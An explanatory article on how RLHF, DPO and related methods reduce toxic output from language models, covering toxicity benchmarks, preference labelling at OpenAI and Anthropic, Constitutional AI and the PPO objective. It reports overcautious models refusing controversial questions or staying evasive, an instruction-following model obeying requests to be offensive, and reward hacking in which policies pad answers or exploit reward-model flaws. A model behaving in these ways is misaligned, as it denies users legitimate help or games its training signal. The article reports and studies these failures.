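# How RLHF and DPO steer language models away from toxic content

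## Why language models produce toxic text and how it is measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO) are two ways of training a language model on human judgements about its answers. In both, people compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Training then makes the model more likely to give answers like the better one and less likely to give answers like the worse one. In RLHF, developers first use the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. They then train the language model to give answers that score well. DPO skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Developers use both methods for many purposes, including teaching a chatbot to follow instructions. They also use them to keep a model from abusing people or helping them break the law, which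 it will do fairly readily without such training.

### Where the abuse comes from

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. In the first and longest phase of training, software feeds it passages from a huge collection of text and adjusts the network's internal numbers so that each token that actually came next would have received a slightly higher probability. Many such adjustments produce a base model, which has not yet been trained on preferences. To generate text, software draws a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs* (Ji, Goldstein and Lohn, 2023) describes such models as "complex probability-calculating machines" with no built-in way to check whether their output is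 useful, correct or harmful.

This procedure does not distinguish polite sentences from abusive ones. If a certain insult often follows a certain phrase on the web, a good base model gives that insult a high probability after that phrase. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman et al., 2020) used an automatic classifier to estimate how many of the web pages used to train OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) were toxic. The estimate was 4.3% of roughly 8 million, even though OpenAI had excluded a list of offensive Reddit forums when it gathered the pages. The estimate for an open imitation of the same collection was 2.1%.

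The prompt largely determines which part of this material a base model imitates. *GLaM* (2021), a report on a Google language model, found that the toxicity of a continuation closely follows that of the prompt. Harmless prompts can also lead to toxic text. Gehman and colleagues examined the prompts that most reliably produced it. Many were toxic themselves, but the innocuous ones tended to contain an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase such as "full of". That makes sense for a text predictor, because people online often quote heated speech and "full of" has a well-known vulgar ending. Even without a prompt, all five models the team tested could be expected to produce something toxic within 100 attempts.

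### Toxic, illegal and undesired content

Discussions of "harmful" output often group together toxic wording, help with illegal acts, and material that a developer simply does not want its product to write. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists hateful text, erotic material and content useful for planning attacks together. Reducing one kind of output is weak evidence that a model will produce less of the others, because they cause harm in different ways.

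Toxic content is insulting, hateful, threatening or abusive text, and the harm comes from the words themselves. "You're an idiot and nobody asked you" is a mild example. Some definitions are narrower. The hate category in *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the nonprofit MLCommons, covers only text that demeans people for sensitive personal characteristics, so it would exclude this example.

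Help with illegal acts is harmful because of what it enables. In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) describes a user who wants to replicate a doctor's signature to get an insurance claim approved faster. Instructions for doing so could be entirely polite, so a classifier that looks for rude language would not flag them. *AILuminate* therefore assesses answers by their function. An answer may describe a crime but may not "enable, encourage, or endorse" it.

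Undesired content is anything else a developer's content policy rules out, and it is often lawful. One example in the same edition of the Model Spec is a steamy story about two people on a train, which the model should write without the explicit parts. OpenAI added that it was exploring ways to allow erotica in age-appropriate settings, so the rule depended on a product decision as much as on a view about harm. *AILuminate* classes sexual content as a "contextual" hazard, which is unacceptable in an application for children but may be wanted elsewhere. Testers can leave the category out. Content policies also change, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a reorganized edition in October 2026.

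Disallowed content is the umbrella term for anything the developer's policy prohibits the model from producing. When OpenAI tests GPT-5.6, it counts an output as a failure if OpenAI's own policy disallows it. The categories of disallowed content partly overlap, since a threat is abusive language and often also a crime. The Singapore government agency's risk taxonomy in *Measuring What Matters* (2025) has one level for conduct that is socially condemned but not necessarily illegal and a higher level for clearly illegal activity. In the system card for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI renamed its "violence" test "gore" to separate bloody descriptions from requests about violent crime.

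### The standard test

Most measurements of toxic wording are based on the prompts that Gehman and colleagues published. They took sentences from web pages linked on Reddit, scored each for toxicity, and drew 25,000 from each of four equal bands of the scale. They then split each sentence in half and used the first half as a prompt. This gave about 100,000 prompts of some 12 tokens each, of which about 22,000 are themselves toxic and 77,000 are not. Testers collect 25 continuations of each prompt because the model's tokens are sampled randomly, and a single sample could easily miss the toxic ones.

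The team also flagged a "challenge" subset of openings from which every untreated model produced at least one continuation scoring 0.9 for toxicity. The paper reports 1,225 such openings, while later researchers use a flagged set of about 1,200.

Half of the full sentences sampled scored 0.5 or more for toxicity, but only 22% of their openings did, so over a third of the "non-toxic" prompts come from sentences that a human writer finished in a toxic way. The test is designed to elicit toxic text, and its figures overstate how often a model would turn abusive in ordinary use.

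The scores come from the Perspective API, an online service from Google that rates a text from 0 to 1. It defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that would probably make others leave the conversation. Its developers trained the underlying classifier on reader comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites, and calibrated its scores as probabilities. A score of 0.9 therefore means that the text is very likely toxic, not that it is more toxic than one scoring 0.6. Researchers usually use 0.5 as the threshold for calling a text toxic. When Gehman and colleagues judged 100 GPT-2 outputs by hand, they agreed with the classifier on 80%, and they warn that it relies on swear words and overestimates the toxicity of text that mentions minorities. Some newer work, such as *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026), scores the challenge prompts with an open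 classifier called Detoxify instead.

Two numbers summarize the result, and *DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad evaluation of OpenAI's GPT models, defines both clearly. For expected maximum toxicity, the tester takes the highest score among the 25 continuations of each prompt and averages these maxima over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more. Here is the calculation with invented scores, and five continuations per prompt to keep it short:

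| Prompt | Scores of the continuations | Highest score | Any at 0.5 or above? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The neighbours met on Sunday to" | 0.05, 0.10, 0.62, 0.08, 0.20 | 0.62 | Yes |
| "My brother's cooking is" | 0.04, 0.30, 0.12, 0.07, 0.22 | 0.30 | No |

Expected maximum toxicity is (0.62 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.46. Toxicity probability is 50%, because one of the two prompts produced at least one toxic continuation. Yet only one continuation in ten is toxic, and the average score is 0.18. The first two measures depend on the most toxic continuation for each prompt, so drawing more continuations can raise them but not lower them.

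### How toxic untreated models are

The most recent baseline comes from *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, May 2026), which repeated the test on the smallest GPT-2 and found that 4.2% of its continuations scored 0.5 or more. Gehman and colleagues had reported that the same model had a 48% chance of producing at least one such continuation in 25 tries on a non-toxic prompt. Most of the gap arises because the 2026 study drew only one continuation per prompt. If every continuation carried an independent 4.2% risk, the chance of at least one toxic result in 25 would be 1 − 0.958²⁵, or about 66%. The real figure should be lower if the risk is concentrated in certain prompts, as the 48% figure is. The comparison is only rough, since the two teams used different selections of prompts and ran the classifier six years apart.

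With 25 continuations per prompt as the standard, base models look like this:

| Base model | Source | Non-toxic prompts: expected maximum, probability | Toxic prompts: expected maximum, probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Gehman and colleagues | 0.51, 48% | 0.75, 88% |
| GPT-3 (Davinci) | Gehman and colleagues | 0.52, 50% | 0.75, 87% |
| GPT-3 (Davinci) | *DecodingTrust* | 0.43, 31% | 0.84, 100% (challenge subset) |

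Newer base models also produce toxic text. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) tested several of them on the prompts from *DecodingTrust*. On the two toxicity measures, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.35 and 20% for non-toxic prompts and 0.84 and 99% for toxic ones. The base versions of Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B scored within a couple of points of that. The paper describes the two measures loosely, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but they clearly show that a base model given an abusive opening and enough tries almost always continues with toxic text.

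Toxicity rates are much safer to compare within one paper than between papers. The two rows for GPT-3 show 50% from one team and 31% from another for the same model, so a good part of any difference between papers may come from the choice of prompts, the sampling settings or the state of the classifier. The fall from 48% to 20% on non-toxic prompts may therefore not reflect progress in base models.

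### What developers tried before preference training

The obvious remedy is to remove abusive text from the training data. Ji and colleagues cite a study in which filtering reduced harmful output, but the filtered models did consistently worse on standard benchmarks. Filters can also remove dialects and text by and about minorities. Training a finished base model further on clean documents takes less compute. When Gehman and colleagues did this to GPT-2, its toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts fell from 48% to 23%.

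Other methods leave the model unchanged and intervene while it generates text. Banning a list of swear words barely reduced toxicity, to 43%. PPLM, which uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the network's internal state during generation, reached 17%. That figure understates its toxicity because the team generated only 10 continuations per prompt, as each took 14 seconds instead of 0.2. DExperts, a later method, adds two smaller steps to generation by running one extra model trained on clean comments and another trained on toxic ones. For each token, it raises the probability if the clean model rates the token as more likely than the toxic model does, and lowers it otherwise. Surana and colleagues found that DExperts cut toxic continuations from 4.2% to zero but made generation about ten times slower. On prompts designed to elicit hate without slurs, 1.5% of continuations still scored as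 toxic.

A tenfold slowdown on every answer is hard to justify for a company serving millions of users, whereas training that changes the model itself adds no computation once it is finished. The changes also remain in the model when others download it, while an external filter can be left out. All the steering methods above depend on a word list or on examples labelled for toxicity, which do little to catch polite instructions for forging a signature, though a person reading the whole answer can see what is wrong with it.

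Further training on clean text changes the model, but it provides only examples to imitate. A preference pair also provides an example to avoid. It consists of two answers to the same prompt, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. If the prompt is a complaint about a neighbour's barking dog, the preferred answer might suggest a friendly chat with the neighbour, and the rejected one might call the neighbour a moron. Training on many such pairs shifts probability from answers like the rejected one to answers like the preferred one.

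The model undergoing this training is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term that here means the language model as a probability distribution over its possible answers to a prompt. Developers also keep a reference model, a frozen copy from before preference training began, because a policy can avoid insults in useless ways, such as answering every prompt with the same bland sentence. To discourage this, they add a KL (Kullback-Leibler) penalty, which is zero when the policy gives answers the same probabilities as the reference model and grows as the two diverge. A heavy penalty keeps the policy fluent but preserves more of its old behavior, including the bad parts, while a light one lets it change further but leaves more room for it to go wrong.

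## How comparison data tells a model what is unacceptable

A preference pair records which answer was preferred, but not why. Nothing in the barking-dog pair marks the insult as the problem, and the rejected answer might also be shorter or badly spelled. The model learns whatever tends to separate preferred from rejected answers across many thousands of pairs. What it comes to treat as unacceptable therefore depends on who writes the prompts, where the answers come from, and what instructions the people comparing them receive.

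### InstructGPT: about forty contractors

InstructGPT was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives more detail than developers usually do about how the company collected the comparisons.

Customers supplied about 26,600 of the training prompts in the comparison data, and contractors wrote another 6,600. The customers were trying out earlier InstructGPT models on OpenAI's website, where they saw a notice that the company might train on what they typed. OpenAI took at most 200 prompts from each user and filtered out personal information. Many prompts were ordinary requests for stories, ideas or summaries. Only about 7% were marked as sensitive, so most of the comparisons had little to do with toxicity or crime.

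The answers came from OpenAI's own models, mostly from a version of GPT-3 that the company had first trained to imitate example answers written by contractors. Labelers could choose only among these answers, so if all of them were rude, the least rude one still ranked first.

A labeler saw one prompt with four to nine answers, scored each answer from 1 to 7, and filled in a list of yes/no flags. Separate flags covered sexual content, violent content, denigration of a protected class, harmful advice, and encouraging or failing to discourage violence or self-harm. The labeler then ranked the answers from best to worst. Ranking saves labor because K answers contain K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36, minus any ties, which OpenAI dropped.

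The reward model learned from the rankings alone, so if a labeler flagged an answer as denigrating but still ranked it first, training would push the model towards it. OpenAI used the flags to evaluate finished models, but the sexual, violent and denigrating categories came up too rarely to show significant differences. It had also tried asking labelers whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but stopped because they had to speculate too much about how someone might use the text.

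OpenAI changed its instructions to labelers about harm between training and the final evaluations. During training, it told them to put helpfulness to the user first. If a user asked for harmful content, labelers were supposed to rank a well-written harmful answer above a refusal. For the final evaluations, OpenAI told them that being truthful and harmless usually mattered more than being helpful, though they could favor a much more helpful answer if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the stakes were low.

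The team knew about this mismatch and left it to future work. The finished model mostly did what users asked, even when that could cause harm. When told to be as biased and offensive as possible, it wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. Comparison training has no built-in preference for harmless text, so the model learned the obedience that OpenAI's labelers rewarded.

### Anthropic: picking the worse answer

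*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected separate datasets for helpfulness and harmlessness. For helpfulness, workers chatted with a model about any text-based task, saw two answers at each turn and picked the better one. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into using toxic language or helping with something like a bank robbery. At each turn they picked the *more harmful* answer, and the conversation continued from that answer. For training, Anthropic labeled the other answer as the preferred one.

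Having workers choose the worse answer is a sensible way to find a model's weaknesses, since they can follow a bad answer and see how much worse the conversation gets. But it is poor for collecting examples of good behavior, because the conversations tend to deteriorate and few show a model recovering from a bad turn. The team advised others to have workers choose the better answer instead.

Anthropic also left "harmful" largely undefined, hoping that many people's intuitions would give more varied data than a rulebook. It discarded comparisons in which the worker expressed only the weakest available preference. It did not select workers by how often they agreed with others. When its researchers later judged a sample of the same pairs, they agreed with the workers about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The project produced about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness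 comparisons.

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, checked what the workers had ended up preferring. They read a random tenth of the preferred answers in the harmlessness data, about 4,200 in all:

| Preferred answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Declines for safety reasons, or explains the harm and gives advice | 11.8% |
| Harmless only because the model failed, for example by repeating the question or producing gibberish | 44.5% |
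| Still harmful, but less so than the alternative | 43.7% |

The researchers did the sorting themselves, and another team would do it somewhat differently. But only a very different sorting would turn 11.8% into a majority.

A pair can still be useful training data when its preferred answer is harmful. If a vaguely insulting answer is preferred to a detailed threat, training on the pair shifts probability toward the less harmful answer. But the pair doesn't show at what point an answer becomes acceptable. When the preferred answer fails to understand a nasty request, the model can learn that misunderstanding such requests is a good way to respond to them.

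Workers also differed widely in what they tried to provoke. One asked what the model would write while eating alphabet soup, and others asked about bestiality and violent crime. Every pair has equal weight in the data. Researchers still use the dataset. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) trains on about 36,000 of the harmlessness comparisons and calls the dataset a standard benchmark.

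### One request, four answers

Suppose a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The request comes from Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, another Anthropic paper, where the model first complies by recommending a made-up hacking app. After revision, it explains that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might land the user in legal trouble. A labeler might also see a bare refusal ("I can't answer that") or partial help, which declines the break-in but suggests asking the neighbour for a guest password. Different pairings of these four answers teach different things:

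| Preferred | Rejected | What the pair rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | Compliance | Withholding the method, but also being brief and giving no reason |
| Explained refusal | Compliance | Withholding the method and giving a reason |
| Explained refusal | Bare refusal | Giving a reason; neither answer helps with the hacking |
| Partial help | Explained refusal | Finding a lawful way to meet the user's need |

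Swapping the two answers in the last row would reward a model for giving only the lecture. No single row shows how broadly a model should apply the lesson. A model trained only on the first row could reduce its loss by refusing anything that mentions wifi, including a question about securing one's own router. To prevent this, the data also need pairs that rank a helpful answer to the router question above a refusal.

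Anthropic ran into the problem in the first row. Its early workers judged only which answer was more harmful, and few answers are less harmful than "I can't answer that." The resulting model often refused controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. In later tests, Anthropic told workers to prefer the more thoughtful of two equally harmless answers. The harmlessness ratings of its helpful-only model and its helpful-and-harmless model were then much closer. Anthropic had also switched to a different pool of workers, which could have affected the ratings, but the new instruction is the most likely explanation.

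"I can't" is also ambiguous, since it may mean that the model lacks the ability or that it shouldn't do the task. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) uses this distinction to build a taxonomy of 16 kinds of refusal, and annotates more than 8,600 examples from public training datasets. An ordinary preference label does not record which kind of refusal the labeler preferred, so a developer who wants honest explanations has to ask labelers for them.

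### Rubrics and AI labels

When OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, it found that RLHF left the model giving criminal advice in some cases and refusing innocent requests in others. It put part of the blame on vague instructions to labelers. To steer the model more precisely, it added a second source of reward. A GPT-4 classifier received an answer, usually with its prompt, and a multiple-choice rubric that people had written. It then sorted the answer into a category such as:

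- a refusal in the desired style
- a refusal in an undesired style, such as an evasive or rambling one
- an answer containing disallowed content
- a safe answer that does not refuse

OpenAI then rewarded refusals on prompts that asked for harmful material and answers on prompts it knew to be safe. A grader using a rubric can reject every candidate answer, whereas a grader forced to choose between two bad answers has to prefer one. A rubric can also specify style in detail. One of OpenAI's examples had separate options for a bare apology and for a refusal that gives reasons. OpenAI kept the human comparisons but rewrote some that conflicted with the rubric.

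Anthropic had already gone further with *Constitutional AI*, which replaced all human labels for harm. In the first of its two stages, a model answers a hostile prompt, criticizes its own answer under a written principle and rewrites it, as in the wifi example. Anthropic then trained a base model to imitate the rewritten answers.

In the second stage, the newly trained model writes two answers to each hostile prompt. Another model chooses between them using one of 16 principles drawn at random. One principle is to choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The probabilities that the judging model assigns to the two answers become the label, so a near tie might be recorded as 55% to 45% instead of as a clear win. These graded labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones.

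Anthropic made 182,831 harmlessness comparisons this way and mixed them with 135,296 helpfulness comparisons from people. The rest of the training was standard RLHF. Crowdworkers rated the resulting model as more harmless than models trained on human harm labels, and it was almost never evasive. With too much training, though, it became preachy or added stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". An AI judge is cheap and consistent, but it can repeat the same quirk across the whole dataset. AI can also write the answers being compared, and researchers have deliberately generated toxic text to use as the rejected answers.

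### Training from a written content policy

By 2026, researchers could also leave out the pairs. *PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Alibaba and academic partners, argues that new rules arrive faster than anyone can collect examples for them. Its method needs only the text of a content policy. A strong model reads the policy and writes requests that would violate it. The model in training answers each request twice, once with the policy in its prompt and once without.

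The team keeps the requests on which the content policy makes the most difference. It measures this with a score:

*s* = (average log-probability per token of the unguided answer) − (average log-probability per token of the guided answer)

The model computes both averages without seeing the content policy. Suppose the unguided answer averages −0.4 and the guided one −1.9. The score is the difference, 1.5, so the model strongly favors its own answer and can learn from this request. If the averages were −0.5 and −0.6, the score would be only 0.1, and the team would probably drop the request.

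On the remaining requests, the model answers without the content policy in its prompt. Training reduces the gap, measured by KL divergence, between its next-token probabilities and those of a copy that has the policy in its prompt. No human or AI marks one answer as better than another.

The team reports average rates of unsafe answers across four safety tests, two of which use jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It also used a test of harmless requests that look suspicious, where a higher score means fewer over-refusals. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the results were:

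| Version | Unsafe answers, average | Score on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.5% | 94.4 |
| Content policy in the prompt only | 19.3% | 85.2 |
| Trained with PolicyAlign | 7.0% | 88.8 |

The original model already gave unsafe answers to only about 2% or fewer of the plainly harmful requests, and nearly all of the improvement came on jailbreaks. The experiment is good evidence that a written content policy can further improve a model that has already had safety training, but it doesn't settle whether such a policy could replace preference pairs from the start.

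Outsiders cannot easily tell how much human comparison data the leading laboratories still use. In 2024, von Recum and colleagues noted that little was known about these datasets because they were largely proprietary. In June 2026, Wu and colleagues, several of whom work on Alibaba's Qwen models, still described safety training as typically dependent on example answers or preference pairs. Their description suggests that pairs remain common, but they did not specify who labels them, and a precise figure for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google would be a guess.

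### Whose judgement the labels express

Ouyang and colleagues write that they aligned InstructGPT to the preferences of a specific group of people, and they don't claim to have captured "human values". The labelers were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room, so their preferences also shaped the model. Customers supplied most of the prompts, and for much of the project OpenAI selected them from a waiting list that had started with its own employees. A customer's interests may also differ from those of the people who use its product, for instance if the customer wants to keep them online as long as possible.

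The labelers also disagreed with one another, and any two of them gave the same verdict on 72.6% of comparisons. If, ignoring ties, the disagreement were spread evenly over all pairs and each labeler sided with the majority with probability *p*, then *p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.726. This gives *p* ≈ 0.84, so about one label in six would go against the majority. If instead labelers were unanimous on some pairs and split evenly on the rest, the figure would be just over one in four. Most comparisons were labeled by only one person, so the training data usually cannot show which labels other labelers would have disputed.

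Careless work is probably not the main cause of the disagreement, since even researchers on an earlier summarization project agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. Screening does not seem to have created an artificial consensus either. OpenAI had chosen its labelers partly for agreement with its own researchers, but a second group that skipped the screening agreed with each other slightly more often than the screened group, at 77.3%. Reward models trained on some of the labelers also predicted the choices of others nearly as well, with 69.6% accuracy against 72.4% for the labelers they were trained on. The preferences were evidently not peculiar to a few individuals. But all of these labelers were hired through the same two channels, so the results are weak evidence of what other people would prefer.

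One person's ratings can also be inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored in two preference datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, and counted a gap of 15 points or more as inconsistent. Such gaps were common enough to cast doubt on whether every label reflects a stable preference. Some gaps may be reasonable, since the software that matches prompts can miss differences that matter to a person.

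Collecting more labels per pair would show where labelers disagree, but someone would still have to decide what to do about it. Ouyang and colleagues doubt that the average preference is always the right target. For text that disproportionately affects a minority group, they suggest that labelers from that group might deserve more weight.

Written principles make the choice easier to inspect, but someone still has to write them. Anthropic's researchers picked their 16 in what they call a "fairly ad hoc" way and thought a wider group should eventually redo the job. The training works the same way whoever supplies the rules, including a government such as China's, which requires refusal datasets.

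## How RLHF turns comparisons into changed behaviour

RLHF usually starts by training the language model to imitate example answers. Developers then train a reward model and use it to train the policy. People write or judge text in the first two stages. In the third, the reward model can score millions of answers that nobody reads. This makes the method affordable, but it also means that any flaw in the reward model can strongly affect the policy.

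### Learning by imitation

A base model given the question "What is the capital of France?" might continue with the same question about Germany (an example from Lambert's 2026 textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to answer instead. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues trained the model on contractors' example answers to about 13,000 prompts, going through the set 16 times. After the first pass, the model got worse at predicting examples it had not seen, but labelers still rated its answers higher with further passes.

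The fine-tuned model then serves as both the starting policy and the reference model.

### From comparisons to scores

To build the reward model, OpenAI took a fine-tuned model and replaced its last layer, which produces token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. For each preference pair, training reduces this loss:

loss = −log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) )

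The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns the gap between the two scores into a probability that a labeler would choose the preferred answer. Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model. Equivalently, a gap of d means odds of eᵈ to 1 that the labeler would choose the preferred answer.

Suppose the friendly answer about the barking dog scores 1 and the answer calling the neighbor a moron scores −2. The gap is 3, so the reward model predicts a 95% probability that a labeler prefers the friendly answer. The loss is 0.05, so training barely changes the scores. If the scores were reversed, the loss would be 3.05 and training would shift them strongly towards the right order.

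Adding 10 to every score would not change the reward model's loss, which depends only on the differences between scores. OpenAI therefore shifted the scores so that its contractors' example answers averaged zero.

The gap between two answers' scores reflects how reliably people prefer one, not how harmful the other is. If a mild insult and a death threat each lose to the same polite answer 95% of the time, they get the same score. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic admit that there is "no good reason" to use the raw score as the reward, beyond simplicity and precedent. They suspected that penalizing bad behaviour more heavily would improve a model's worst answers.

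### What the policy maximizes

In the third stage, training adjusts the policy π to make this quantity as large as possible:

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The average is over prompts and the policy's own answers, π_ref is the reference model, and β sets the weight of the KL penalty. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the same answers, so software can apply the penalty one answer at a time. If an answer is four times as likely under the policy as under the reference model, the logarithm is 1.39, and with β = 0.1 the penalty lowers the answer's score by 0.14. An answer that has become less likely gets a small bonus.

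Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early OpenAI experiment with GPT-2, gave several reasons for the penalty. It prevents repetitive answers and keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid. In their case it also kept the writing coherent and on topic, since labelers judged only its style. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that without a penalty the best possible policy would always give the single highest-scoring answer, even if the reward model captured human preferences perfectly.

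### One update of PPO

Both InstructGPT and Anthropic's early assistant used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). It repeats four steps:

1. **Sample.** The policy answers a batch of prompts, typically several hundred or more. InstructGPT's came from a pool of about 31,000 customer prompts, which needed no human labels.
2. **Score.** The reward model gives each finished answer a number.
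3. **Penalize.** Software compares the policy's probability for each token with the reference model's and subtracts the KL penalty.
4. **Adjust.** Another network, the value model, estimates at each token how much reward will follow. If the answer turns out better than that estimate, training makes the token more likely, and if it turns out worse, less likely. The difference is called the advantage.

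"Proximal" refers to a limit on the last step. PPO compares each token's current probability with its probability when the batch was sampled. If the limit is 20% and a token with a positive advantage started at 10%, the token stops contributing to the update once its probability passes 12%. This prevents one lucky answer from changing the policy drastically. According to Lambert, developers commonly take one to four such steps before discarding the batch and sampling a new one.

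This stage takes much less computation than the original training. For the largest InstructGPT model, OpenAI used about 60 petaflop/s-days on it, less than 2% of the 3,640 it used to train GPT-3.

PPO learns from the policy's own samples, so it can directly change only behaviour that appears in them. If a prompt produces a threat once in 10,000 attempts, the threat may never appear during training, and PPO then can't penalize it. Any improvement has to carry over from training on other answers.

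### Why InstructGPT kept training on web text

PPO made InstructGPT worse at some things that GPT-3 could already do. Scores fell on SQuAD and DROP, two tests of reading comprehension, on HellaSwag, which tests the ability to pick a sensible continuation, and on translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues responded by adding a third term to the objective:

γ × average of log π(x) over text from GPT-3's original training data

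This added term rewards the policy for continuing to predict ordinary text well, and γ sets its weight. Adding it reduced the drops in performance on all the tests and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, though the model still trailed GPT-3 on DROP, a later version of SQuAD, and translation. Labelers liked the model's answers about as much as before.

Increasing β would have been simpler, but when the team tried it, the reward dropped substantially and the scores on DROP and SQuAD never fully recovered. The scores probably didn't recover because the KL penalty compares the two models only on answers to customer prompts, so it does little to protect skills those prompts rarely use. The extra term has a safety drawback because the text it adds can include the same abusive material that the base model learned from, which the team suggested filtering out.

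### Rare, but never impossible

The objective with the KL penalty has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z

The formula multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(reward/β), then divides by Z so that the results add up to 1. Ziegler and colleagues used it in 2019, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. For any policy π, the objective equals β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is largest when the second term is zero, which happens only when π equals π*.

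Take a prompt with just three possible answers. The reference model gives a neutral answer with probability 0.5, a polite one with 0.3 and a toxic one with 0.2, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and −2. With β = 1, the unnormalized weights are 0.5 × e⁰ = 0.5, 0.3 × e¹ = 0.815 and 0.2 × e⁻² = 0.027. They add up to 1.343, so the toxic answer ends up with 0.027/1.343, or about 2.0%. Other values of β give:

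| Policy | Neutral | Polite | Toxic | Average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 30% | 20% | −0.10 | 0 |
| β = 2 | 46.8% | 46.3% | 6.9% | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| β = 1 | 37.2% | 60.7% | 2.0% | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| β = 0.5 | 18.4% | 81.5% | 0.13% | 0.81 | 0.62 |

Halving β from 1 to 0.5 makes the toxic answer about fifteen times rarer, but no positive β reduces its probability to zero, because an exponential is always greater than zero. An always-polite policy would get the full reward of 1, but its KL divergence would be log(1/0.3) = 1.20. With β = 1, its total would be 1 − 1.20 = −0.20, lower than the untrained policy's −0.10.

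In a million conversations, even 0.13% would mean over a thousand toxic answers.

The formula also helps explain why a hostile prompt can undo much of the benefit. Suppose an abusive prompt makes the reference model give the toxic answer 96% of the time and each of the others 2%. With the same rewards and β = 1, the ideal policy is still toxic 64% of the time. Training reduces the odds of the toxic answer relative to each of the others by the same factors as before, but those odds were much higher to begin with.

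A developer could instead aim for a zero probability of unwanted text. Korbak and colleagues describe a target distribution that gives any text containing a curse word a probability of zero and rescales the reference model's probabilities for all other text. A word list is enough to define this target, but training a network to match it is a separate problem.

In practice, training only approximates the ideal solution. After two million sampled continuations, the reward of Ziegler and colleagues' policy was still well below the best achievable at the same KL divergence, though longer training closed most of the gap.

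### The rising price of reward

In the table, lowering β from 2 to 0.5 increases the KL divergence more than sixfold but only about doubles the gain in average reward over the reference model, from 0.43 to 0.91. Bai and colleagues saw a similar pattern in full-sized training runs. For much of training, the gain in reward was roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, so doubling the gain required about four times the divergence.

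They explain that the KL divergence is at its minimum, zero, when the policy equals the reference model, so a small change of size ε increases the divergence in proportion to ε². Nobody has yet optimized the reference model for reward, so the same change can raise the reward in proportion to ε. For small changes, reward therefore grows with the square root of the divergence.

The team took the pattern as a sign that most of RLHF makes fairly small changes to the original model. They also suggested, more tentatively, that training in this range might select among abilities the model already has instead of teaching it new ones. That would fit the exact solution, which only reweights the reference model's answers.

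### When the score stops meaning what it should

RLHF relies on the assumption that a higher score means a better answer, which is weakest for text unlike the reward model's training data. Anthropic's reward models were trained only on answers written by language models. When Anthropic researchers wrote a confident but subtly wrong explanation of US presidential elections, the reward models scored it far above an honest "I don't know".

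Reward models also pick up superficial cues. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) isolated features such as wordiness and found that their average correlation was +0.36 with trained preference models' choices but −0.12 with people's choices. A policy trained with such a reward model can earn more reward by padding its answers, even though people slightly dislike the padding.

Reinforcement learning makes these errors worse, because any kind of answer that scores too highly becomes more common. This is called over-optimization, or reward hacking. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by letting a large reward model stand in for human judgement. This "gold" model labeled about 100,000 comparisons, smaller reward models learned from the labels, and policies then trained against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept climbing,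 while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed this curve:

gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

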